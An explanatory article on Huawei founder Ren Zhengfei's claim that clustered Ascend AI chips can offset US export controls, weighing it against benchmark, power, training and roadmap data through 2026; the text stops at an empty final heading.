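# Huawei, Ren Zhengfei and China's policy of self-reliance in AI chips

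## What Ren Zhengfei said about chips

On 10 June 2025 People's Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, ran a front-page interview with Ren Zhengfei, the founder and chief executive of Huawei. The Shenzhen company makes telecommunications equipment, phones and chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the interview, *The More Open a Country Is* (2025), is about research funding, infrastructure and private enterprise, but two remarks about chips were repeated more widely than the rest. Ren said near the start that Huawei's chips were still a generation behind American ones, and near the end that there was no need to worry about chips, because many of them working together could match the best in the world.

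By then, the United States had been restricting what Huawei, and later all of China, could buy for six years. If Ren was right, the restrictions made China spend more money and use more electricity but did not hold back its AI. Otherwise, Chinese developers who switch from American chips to Huawei's lose something they cannot easily replace.

### The chips and the restrictions

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia, the American market leader, calls its chips GPUs, and Huawei calls its Ascend chips NPUs. Developers use AI chips for training and inference. Training means running huge amounts of data through a model and adjusting the model until it picks up the patterns. Inference means running the finished model to answer users.

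A chip's performance depends heavily on its process node, the generation of chipmaking technology used to make it. Nodes have names like 7 nm or 3 nm, and a newer one fits more transistors into the same area, so the chip does more arithmetic per watt. The newest nodes rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which has never shipped one to China. Performance also depends on memory, because a processor sits idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place right beside the processor, supplies data fast enough to keep it working.

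American export controls targeted Huawei first and China as a whole later. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant that US companies needed special permission to sell it hardware or software (汤, 2019, *华为 5G 与数学*). Huawei seems to have expected this, since TechCentral reported at the time that the company had stockpiled enough components for at least three months. In 2020 Washington extended the ban to chips that foreign factories make with American equipment, and Huawei lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department banned unlicensed exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls in December 2024.

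On 13 May 2025, four weeks before the interview, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke American rules, as Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported. BIS reasoned in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that Chinese firms probably design their advanced chips with American software, or have them made on equipment derived from American technology. The designer therefore probably needed a US licence to send its files to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the chips. Without those licences, the chips are the product of a violation, and a general prohibition in the export rules forbids anyone to knowingly buy, use, finance or service such goods. BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C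 and 910D and threatened penalties up to imprisonment, but exempted people who obtain a chip only to find out what it can do.

The Japan Times reported that the Commerce Department dropped "anywhere in the world" from its statement within about a week, and that China complained the warning undermined the trade talks the two governments had just held in Geneva. The guidance still addressed companies both in the United States and abroad, so the change in wording was smaller than it looks. The warning also had some effect inside China. *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025), an annotated translation of the interview in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites a report in The Information that one Chinese data centre company halted a small order of Huawei chips, and that executives at ByteDance and Tencent feared American scrutiny if their companies adopted the chips.

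### The argument

The People's Daily reporters asked Ren about that warning, and his reply contains the first half of his case. He never set the whole of it out in order. Put together from several answers in the English text, Global Times' *The more open the country, the more it will drive our progress* (2025), it runs roughly as follows:

1. Huawei's single chips are one generation behind American chips.
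2. Mathematics makes up for physics, "non-Moore" methods make up for Moore's Law, and groups of chips make up for the single chip.
3. AI needs ample electricity and a well-developed information network, and China has both.
4. Nobody can choke off software, because it consists of code and algorithms.
5. So there is no need to worry about chips.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which combines three claims. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A company that cannot get the machines for newer nodes cannot keep up that pace, and "non-Moore" seems to cover any gain that does not come from smaller transistors. Lim (2025), in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*, took Ren to mean chip packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one component. Asia Times described a more unusual approach, chips from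 Beihang University that represent a number by how often a signal is high. The Chinese foundry SMIC manufactures them, and they handle touch recognition, instrument panels and flight control, which are very different tasks from training a language model.

In 2012, before the sanctions, Ren told Huawei's laboratory experts that physical methods were nearing saturation and that the company should look to mathematical ones. 汤 gives the example of mathematicians at a research institute that Huawei opened in Russia in 1999, who found a way to remove interference between mobile carriers. This led to a single base station that could serve 2G, 3G and LTE. Algorithms have therefore replaced hardware in Huawei's radio equipment, but they are a less certain remedy for AI chips. A better algorithm narrows the gap with Nvidia only if Nvidia lacks it or gains less from it.

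Clustering, which links many chips to work on one task, is a stronger answer because the side with weaker chips can use more of them. If a chip does a third of the arithmetic of its rival, three of them have the same rated capacity, and if a fifth of that capacity is lost while they wait for one another, it takes about four. Huawei already had a product that worked this way, the CloudMatrix 384. Using four chips in place of one also tends to take more power, so electricity supply matters too. Ren mentioned "east data, west computing", a government programme that shifts computing from the crowded coast to inland regions with more energy to spare.

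The software premise is true in the narrow sense that open-source code crosses borders freely, and Ren expected thousands of open-source projects to meet society's needs. But BIS built its case against the Ascend partly on the American software that Chinese engineers use to design chips. Washington was requiring licences for sales of such software to China in the weeks around the interview, a restriction it lifted in July 2025. The quality of the software also matters. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist writing in the Taipei Times, noted that Huawei's tools were far behind Nvidia's and that most Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, had already built their models on Nvidia's platform.

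Clustering makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, so Ren's argument also depends on Huawei having enough chips. He did not say how many it could make. In October 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, told reporters that Ascend supply fell far short of demand inside China, according to 母 (2026), in *华为开创AI时代计算架构*.

Ren said the real difficulties lie in education and in building up a supply of talent. He put Huawei's research spending at about 180 billion yuan (25 billion dollars) a year. About 60 billion of that goes to basic research, where the company sets its scientists no targets, and the other 120 billion goes to product development, where it does. He added that China would not catch up with the United States without theory, which implies that he did not think it had already caught up. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, ranks the problems differently. He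 told new employees in 2026 that China was about level with the United States in AI talent and relatively behind in computing power, as 杨 (2026) reported in *华为高管：虚心向苹果学习供应链，在计算领域目标是成为英伟达*. On Guo's account, chips are the problem to worry about, though Ren may have been thinking of the next few decades and Guo of the present.

### A generation behind, and level with the best

Schneider interrupted his own translation at the line about chip worries to ask what had happened to the earlier talk of being behind. Thorbecke thought both statements could be true, and on the face of it she is right. The earlier statement is about a single chip, while the later one is about what a large group of chips can compute. A group of weaker chips can match the computing power of a group of better ones if it has more of them.

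Distinguishing the chip from the system removes one contradiction but leaves another, because Ren described the results of clustering in three different ways. In his answer about the American warning, he said they were good enough for practical use (达到实用状况, roughly "reach a usable state"). A little later, he said clustering was enough to meet "our current needs". By the end of the interview, he said the results could match the most advanced in the world. All three statements are about the system, but the last claims more than the first, since a usable system can still take twice as long as its rival or cost twice as much to run.

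The weakest of the three claims is easy to accept, and it suits the kind of AI that Ren tends to talk about. Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei’s Latest Remarks on AGI, Quantum, Talent, Compute* summarises a November 2025 exchange with programming champions and their coaches. Ren told them that the United States was pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, while China cared more about uses in places like mines and cement plants. A mine may need only a modest model. A company that wants to train a model as good as the best American ones needs the strongest claim to be true, and it needs to know what the training would cost. Ren gave no benchmark for that claim, and he didn't say which American chip he meant when he put the gap at one generation.

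### Why he might have said it

Ren seems candid when he tells the national press that Huawei's chips are inferior, since saying so goes against his interest as a seller. Customers were also behaving as if they agreed. Thorbecke pointed out that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had spent billions hoarding Nvidia chips before new restrictions arrived, and that most large Chinese technology companies had yet to place major orders with Huawei. She also cited reports that Huawei's units tended to overheat.

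The confident half of the interview looks more like reassurance for readers at home. American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in London on the day it appeared. Yang argues in *Recalibrating China's Tech Nationalism* that no private entrepreneur gets such prominence in the People's Daily without Xi Jinping's approval, and calls the interview a political signal. That is a reasonable inference from the placement, but it doesn't show who wanted each sentence included.

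Schneider suspects that Ren was being tactical. He thinks Huawei and the Chinese government have every incentive to play down what Huawei and SMIC can do. Beijing remembers the backlash against Made in China 2025, an industrial plan whose open ambition alarmed foreign governments. It would now like Washington to believe that relaxing the controls on what chipmakers need, or enforcing them loosely, would concede little. This explains why Ren said that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements, but not why, on the same page, he claimed parity with the best. One could answer that the boast serves the same end by suggesting that the controls do not work and so are not worth keeping. But if modesty and boasting both count as evidence for the theory, nothing Ren said in the interview could count against it.

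Ren's tone may have varied because he was answering different questions. He was modest when the reporters asked about an American warning, and confident when they asked about China's prospects in AI. His claim that Huawei's individual chips lag behind American ones is the easiest of his technical claims to believe, because he had the least reason to invent it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, meanwhile said the opposite, calling Huawei one of the most formidable technology companies in the world. *Huawei founder optimistic in face of US curbs* (Ma, 2025), in the state-run China Daily, reported that Huang had told Bloomberg Huawei's AI chips now competed with Nvidia's high-end products. He also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95% to 50%, a figure that The Information found hard to confirm. Export controls had cost Nvidia billions of dollars, and the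 best case for lifting them is that they only help a strong Chinese rival. Because Huang stood to gain from praising Huawei, his word is no better a guide to the Ascend than Ren's, even though praise from a competitor is normally good evidence.

### Ren's position in 2026

In May 2026 He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, presented an alternative to Moore's Law called the "Tau Scaling Law", a design principle that seeks gains by shortening time inside the chip instead of shrinking its parts. In remarks on Huawei's internal network, which the state-backed Science and Technology Daily reported on 24 July, Ren called it "the only path forward for Huawei to break the siege". Cao (2026) writes in *Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law* that this was Ren's first public endorsement of the idea. Ren said that other manufacturers could choose among several routes, whereas tens of thousands of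 Huawei employees had worked for six years to find one that was viable. He denied any wish to disrupt or replace anything.

Ren was more pessimistic here than in the People's Daily, where he had said there was "no need to worry." He now described a matter of survival with only one way out. The audience explains some of the difference, since Ren was speaking to staff, and his words also serve as the preface to a book on Huawei's management. But Huawei's technical position had hardly changed. It still could not use EUV machines and was still looking for gains that did not depend on them.

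In October, Ren gave an interview in Shenzhen to two reporters from The New York Times, which published it on 26 November 2026. Stan (2026), in *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, reports that Ren asked them to pass on his thanks to Donald Trump, whose first administration had put Huawei on the Entity List. Ren said that after the crackdown, Huawei became "a company of our own country". He also predicted that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips.

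That prediction is new. In June 2025 he had talked about catching up and working around a deficit that he took for granted. Now he predicts overtaking in chips, which he had called a generation behind, and "eventually" sets no date for checking the claim. Stan paired the prediction with an estimate that Huawei would make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. His thanks to Trump are more credible, at least in part. Sanctions did push Huawei to develop its own technology and gave Chinese buyers a reason to want a domestic supplier. But that doesn't show that Huawei's chips are better than they would have been if TSMC had kept making them.

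Other parts of Ren's argument stayed the same. In August 2026, when he met the chairman of the state power company China Huaneng, he again named electricity and telecommunications networks as China's advantages in AI, if a post on the Sina portal by 手机风向标 (2026), *任正非谈AI与就业*, is accurate.

Xu Zhijun defended self-reliance in October 2026. In the exchange that 母 recorded, he told reporters that China could not go on depending on a seller who agrees to sell a chip one day and refuses the next. He said China's own chips might be somewhat less advanced, but China would at least have them.

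## Whether clustering can make up for weaker chips

Every large AI data centre, including those that use the best American chips, links its chips into clusters, so clustering alone gives Huawei no advantage. For Ren's argument to work, Huawei has to link more chips than its rivals do and still get most of the computing power the extra chips should add.

In an ordinary cluster, a chip has fast links to the few other chips in its own server and much slower links to chips in other servers. *MixServe* (2026), which tests ways of running large models, used Nvidia H20 servers in which chips exchanged up to 900 gigabytes a second, while the network between servers ran at 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) a second. A supernode extends the fast network over many servers, so that software can treat all their chips as one machine. A data centre can then join several supernodes over a slower network.

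### Why the chips do not simply add up

A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so engineers spread it over many chips. Most recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek-R1, for example, sends each token to eight of 256 experts in a layer. If those experts are on different chips, data has to travel to them and back, layer after layer, and chips that finish early have to wait for the slowest.

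This exchange takes a lot of time. Huawei's xDeepServe team (2025) found in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* that it took at least 25% of the time spent on the experts, even on a supernode. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) used DeepSeek's figures in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* to calculate that a naive version of its V4 model would spend close to half of that time on communication. Good software hides much of the delay by computing one batch while another is in transit.

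Training adds further losses. If engineers put successive layers on different chips, the later chips sit idle until the first batch reaches them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts that idle time at roughly 15–25% with four stages. The losses need not get much worse as a cluster grows. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) kept about 90% efficiency when they went from 384 to 12,288 processor units on an Intel supercomputer, so 32 times the hardware did about 29 times the work. But utilisation, the share of a chip's rated performance used for useful arithmetic, can be low to begin with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a training run on Nvidia's B300, or 18% once slow restarts are included.

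The useful output of a cluster is therefore the number of chips times each chip's rated performance times utilisation. Nvidia's customers lose most of their rated performance too, so to compete, Huawei only needs utilisation that isn't much lower than Nvidia's.

### Inside the CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's main example of clustering in 2025 was the CloudMatrix 384, a supernode of 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 Kunpeng CPUs, Huawei's general-purpose processors, which manage the work. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its layout. Each server holds eight Ascends, four CPUs and seven switch chips. Forty-eight servers fill 12 racks, and another four racks hold only a second tier of switches.

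The wiring between the two tiers makes this one machine. The second tier has seven separate groups of 16 switch chips, one for each of the seven switches in a server. Each server switch links to all 16 chips in its group, and each chip has 48 ports, one per server. The links leaving a server can carry as much data as the links inside it, so traffic doesn't queue at the exit ("no oversubscription" in networking terms). Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% below bandwidth within one, and that the delay grows by less than a microsecond.

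Spreading a fast network over 16 racks requires optical links. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number of optical transceivers at 6,912, or 18 for every Ascend chip. These parts turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with optics and two tiers of switches in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted the same drawbacks, and its cloud service needs elaborate software to detect and recover from failed links.

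Patel and colleagues compared the CloudMatrix with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's supernode of 72 Blackwell chips. They put the CloudMatrix at 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, and the Nvidia system at about 180. Huawei uses 5.3 times as many chips, each with a little under a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip, so the total is 1.7 times Nvidia's. The CloudMatrix also has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

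On those figures, the CloudMatrix does more useful arithmetic than the NVL72 as long as its utilisation is at least 60% of Nvidia's. This generous margin makes Ren's claim about groups of chips plausible for a machine of this size. The fast network also matters in its own right. When Shan and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 on a GB200 NVL72, they got up to five times the output of B200 chips, also from the Blackwell generation, in settings that favour total output over speed for each user. They attribute the advantage of such racks mainly to keeping the traffic between experts on the fast network, whereas eight-chip servers have to send it over the slow one.

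### The price in electricity

The CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times the power of the NVL72 and does 1.7 times the arithmetic, so each operation takes about 2.5 times the energy. The energy penalty depends on the workload, because the CloudMatrix needs only 1.9 times the power for the same memory bandwidth and 1.2 times for the same memory capacity.

Patel and colleagues think China has enough power for this and is limited only by how many good chips and how much memory it can make. They point out that since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has, from coal as well as solar, wind, hydro and nuclear. Chinese designers can therefore spread chips over 16 racks and connect them with optical links, while American designers who expect a power shortage pack them densely to save electricity.

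This supports what Ren said about electricity, but even with a large national supply, the company that runs the machine has to pay for the extra energy for as long as the system operates. A bigger problem for Ren's argument is that clustering makes a shortage of silicon worse.

### Running models: the DeepSeek-R1 test

Rated petaflops are a theoretical maximum. Zuo and colleagues also measured the system's actual performance running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They used 256 of the 384 chips, 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. During prefill, the model processes the prompt, and speed is limited mostly by arithmetic. During decode, it generates the answer, and memory speed matters more because the chip has to fetch data from memory for every new token.

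The main results were 6,688 tokens a second per chip in prefill and 1,943 in decode, or 4.45 and 1.29 when divided by the chip's rated performance in trillions of operations a second (TFLOPS). The Ascend beat every Nvidia result in the comparison on this adjusted measure, but not all of them on raw throughput per chip.

| System | Prefill, tokens/s per chip | Prefill per TFLOPS | Decode, tokens/s per chip | Decode per TFLOPS |
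|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, normal | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| Ascend 910C, ideal load balance | 6,688 | 4.45 | – | – |
| Nvidia H100, normal | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| Nvidia H100, ideal load balance | 7,417 | 3.75 | – | – |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 |

The 6,688 figure is a projection that assumes work is spread perfectly evenly across the experts. In normal operation the chip reached 5,655. It was about 10% slower than the H100 in decode and, with or without that assumption, in prefill. Its throughput per rated TFLOPS is higher because its rating is about 24% lower, at roughly 1,500 TFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic against 1,980 for the H100.

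Dividing by TFLOPS is reasonable for prefill, where it suggests that Huawei's software and network waste little. For decode, it makes the Ascend look better than it is. Decode depends most on memory bandwidth, which is almost the same on the two chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list 3.2 terabytes a second for the 910C and 3.3 for the H100. The Ascend still produced fewer tokens, though it was serving smaller batches. The ratio also leaves out the cost of chips and electricity.

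The H100 dates from 2022, and the H800 is a weakened version that Nvidia made for China. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has about 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit performance and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. The test therefore shows that a CloudMatrix runs a large model about as well per chip as Nvidia's previous generation, which is a good result for a company under sanctions but does not match the best chips.

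### Running models: live traffic in 2026

DeepSeek provided better evidence on Blackwell on 1 December 2026, when it published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's newer Ascend 950. The company said the system was already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the average request was about 98,000 tokens long, half of users waited no more than 277 milliseconds for the first token, and answers came at about 138 tokens a second.

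Caching accounts for much of the short wait. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports a cache hit rate of 97.2%, so the system had already processed nearly all of the input and could look up the results. Only about 2,800 tokens of an average request needed fresh computation. A commercial service should use caching this way, but it makes the 277 milliseconds a poor measure of the chip. The word "substantial" is also vague, and the same software runs on Nvidia's Blackwell.

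DeepSeek's repository includes performance charts for both kinds of chip. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a contributed analysis from 3 December, read the values off them and compared the Ascend 950DT with the B200. On paper the Ascend has about 18% of the B200's 8-bit performance. In prefill it reached about 37% of the B200's output. In decode the result depended on how many users each chip served at once:

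- with 8 users, 93%
- with 64 users, 47%
- with 256 users, 36%

With few users, both chips have spare computing capacity, so the B200's greater capacity gives it little advantage. As the load rises, the B200 uses more of that capacity and its lead grows. The analysis infers from the speed of 138 tokens a second that DeepSeek runs at around 64 users per chip, a load at which two Ascends do roughly the work of one B200. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) compares income and finds a ratio less favourable to the Ascend, which earns about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, a third of what a Blackwell-class chip earns.

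So replacing one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips takes two or three Ascend 950s for this kind of work, rather than the five or six expected from their ratings. Ren's argument is therefore stronger for inference than the chips' specifications suggest. Inference is also the easier case for clustering because different users' requests are largely independent, so a company that outgrows one supernode can send new users to another.

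### Training

In training, all the chips have to keep in step on a single model. A run that needs more than 384 chips therefore has to use the network between supernodes, which has several times less bandwidth than the one inside a CloudMatrix.

Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascend chips. The largest that Zuo and colleagues mention, Pangu Ultra MoE, has 718 billion parameters. But Blablová and Rahman noted in July 2025 that Huawei's disclosed runs had used only several thousand chips, compared with hundreds of thousands at the frontier, and that large Ascend clusters had historically fallen well short of their rated performance. Huawei's success with Pangu was also weak evidence that other companies could train models on Ascend. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers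 on site, and had gone back to Nvidia for training.

Software was a large part of the difficulty. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, translates models written in common tools such as PyTorch into instructions for the chip. It appeared in 2019, twelve years after CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often found CANN unstable and badly documented, and that Huawei sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them switch. This suggests that moving existing work to CANN was harder than Zuo and colleagues imply when they call it "almost friction-free".

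CANN has improved since. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, Shan and colleagues found that only CUDA and CANN ran it properly on the first day, whereas a year earlier only CUDA had done so with DeepSeek's models. By October, Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, were calling Huawei's software ecosystem mature. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) is less positive, describing the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, as a separate codebase with only some of the features available on CUDA. These accounts are compatible, because DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind and Huawei had a strong incentive to get it working on the first day. A developer with an unusual model gets less attention, so CUDA's long head start matters more.

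The training record also improved in 2026. In June the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes far less computing than pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns from raw data. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) still thought that Chinese chips were struggling with training in general. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical account of post-training the V4 models on the CloudMatrix, calls full training of models this large "less explored" on such hardware.

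Pretraining is the harder test, and Chinese companies have now passed it more than once. *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the delivery company Meituan was trained on Huawei chips. In November, China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model that it pretrained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026). *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that the researchers redesigned the model's architecture to suit the chip. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend, though *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) attributes this to unnamed industry sources.

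Ascend clusters can train large models from scratch. How efficiently they do so is less clear, since a finished model doesn't show how many runs crashed or how much sooner Nvidia chips would have finished. Nobody has yet shown an Ascend run anywhere near the size of the largest American ones. China Telecom's 8,192 chips would fill 21 CloudMatrix systems, but their combined rated performance equals that of only about 36 GB200 NVL72 racks, or some 2,600 Nvidia chips.

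### One machine and many

Ren was largely right about a single supernode. Huawei can build a machine from weaker chips that outperforms Nvidia's 2025 equivalent on paper and runs large models well. But it takes about 230 Ascend 910Cs to match the rated arithmetic of 72 Blackwells, and each additional machine needs as many again. Better networks and software can reduce the waste, but they don't increase the supply of chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reported that on 6 December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gave his new model, M4, a score of 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power was the biggest constraint in building it.

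## How far behind Huawei is, per chip and in total

Ren said in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were a generation behind, but he did not say how he measured the gap. He may have meant performance per chip, which is how much arithmetic one Ascend can do compared with one Nvidia chip, or delay, which is how many years Huawei takes to reach a level Nvidia has already reached. Clustering depends on total output, which is performance per chip times the number of chips. A company whose chips are only slightly slower can still be far behind in total output if it makes few of them.

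### Performance and delay

Ren's estimate was about right when he made it. Huawei's best chip was the 910C, which Tom's Hardware rates at up to 800 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, around 80% of Nvidia's H100. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, and Nvidia had by then moved on to the next, Blackwell.

In 2026 the gap is wider. In a September study of Huawei's chips, the research group Epoch AI rated the new Ascend 950 at 1 petaflop in FP8, an 8-bit format. That is half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, so Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is four years behind. In FP4, a 4-bit format that saves memory and time but is less precise, the 950 does 2 petaflops and Nvidia's B300 does 13.5, or 6.75 times as much.

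Epoch AI expected the FP4 gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. It seems to have divided the 35 petaflops of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, by the 2 petaflops of Huawei's 950, because Huawei had planned nothing newer until the end of that year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire had forecast a gap of 17 times. Huawei has since changed its plans, and both figures now look too high.

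### Why the new chip is weaker than the old one

The 950 has about 60% of the 910C's rated performance after adjusting for their different number formats. Companies rarely replace a chip with a slower one, so the 950's design supports McGuire's suspicion that Huawei was having trouble making advanced chips in China.

Each 910C does its arithmetic on two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each. The 950 also has two, but they are only about 400 square millimetres each. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC for the 950. SMIC's process is less mature, which reduces the yield (the share of dies that work) most for large dies. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without one shrinks exponentially as the dies get bigger. At a defect rate that gives a 137-square-millimetre phone chip a yield of 70%,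 an example from Epoch AI, about 18% of dies the size of the 910C's would work, against 35% of dies the size of the 950's. SMIC would therefore get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer with the smaller dies. The 70% is an assumption, but the advantage of smaller dies doesn't depend on the exact number.

Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950DT, for decode and training, has scarce high-bandwidth memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR is for prefill, which needs less memory speed, so Huawei gave it 128 gigabytes of slower memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks this memory is close to LPDDR, a cheaper kind that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT could already supply in quantity.

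The 950 improves on the 910C in some ways. It directly handles FP8 and FP4, two low-precision number formats, which the older chip cannot. It also supports the programming style of Nvidia's CUDA, so developers should find it easier to move their software to it.

### The roadmap and its revision

Huawei published a three-year plan in September 2025 and revised it a year later. This table shows the original plan's specifications, as Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists them.

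| Chip | Launch, 2025 plan | Launch, 2026 revision | FP8, petaflops | FP4, petaflops | Memory speed, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | – | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 960 | Q4 2027 | 960DT Q1 2027, 960PR Q3 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4 | 8 | 14.4 |
| 980 | – | 2029 | – | – | – |

杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, reported that Wang Tao, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced the new dates in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. The 960DT comes three quarters early and the 960PR one quarter early. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reported that the 960PR's FP4 performance was double what was expected, which would make it about 8 petaflops.

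Rubin would then be about nine times as fast in FP4 as a 960 with the originally planned 4 petaflops, and a little over four times as fast as the 960PR, which is much less than 17.5 times. But the improvement is largely confined to FP4. Huawei's new 960 supernode has 4,096 chips and delivers up to 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) in FP8, according to 杨 (2026) in *2026华为全联接大会*. That is 2 petaflops per chip, the same as in the old plan and about what the H100 offered in 2022. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch AI's study written after the announcement, note that Huawei redesigned the chips for low-precision formats and now aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations. They still expect Huawei to be around four years behind until 2030.

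ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) presented the launch as evidence that the gap between China and the United States in AI is narrowing. An earlier launch date helps Huawei, but it doesn't show how many chips will be available on that date.

### Larger supernodes

Huawei also plans to link more chips. In 2025 it announced a supernode of 8,192 Ascend 950s for the end of 2026 and one of 15,488 Ascend 960s for the end of 2027 (RCR Wireless, *Huawei unveils new offering for AI infra at Shanghai event*). The machine it showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024 chips. The 960 supernode it launched in September has up to 4,096. However, a few days later Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, still gave 15,488 for the Atlas clusters. Huawei intends to join supernodes into clusters of up to 512,000 chips, according to Cooter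 (2026) in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*.

In the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot maintain this across thousands of chips, so its 8,192-chip supernode is arranged in levels: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the whole machine. Distant chips have to share links that may be congested. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second per chip, but that is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with the network, not a guaranteed speed between any two chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well the machine performs when all its chips communicate at once.

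At the September conference Huawei offered a simulation instead. It said that communication takes more than 40% of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips built from ordinary eight-chip servers, and that supernodes of about 4,000 chips raise utilisation 2.75-fold. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because eliminating communication that takes 40% of the time would make training at most 1.7 times as fast. A 2.75-fold gain would require communication to take about 64%. Either communication took much more than 40% of the time in the simulation, or the gain includes other improvements.

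The new optical links are a more concrete advance. 董静 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, reports that in the 960 supernode, 5,500 of Huawei's Hi-ONE optical units replace 48,000 ordinary transceivers and save more than 550 kilowatts, or roughly 130 watts per chip. Huawei also says the machine runs twice as long between failures. High power use and failing links were drawbacks of the CloudMatrix.

### Tau Scaling and LogicFolding

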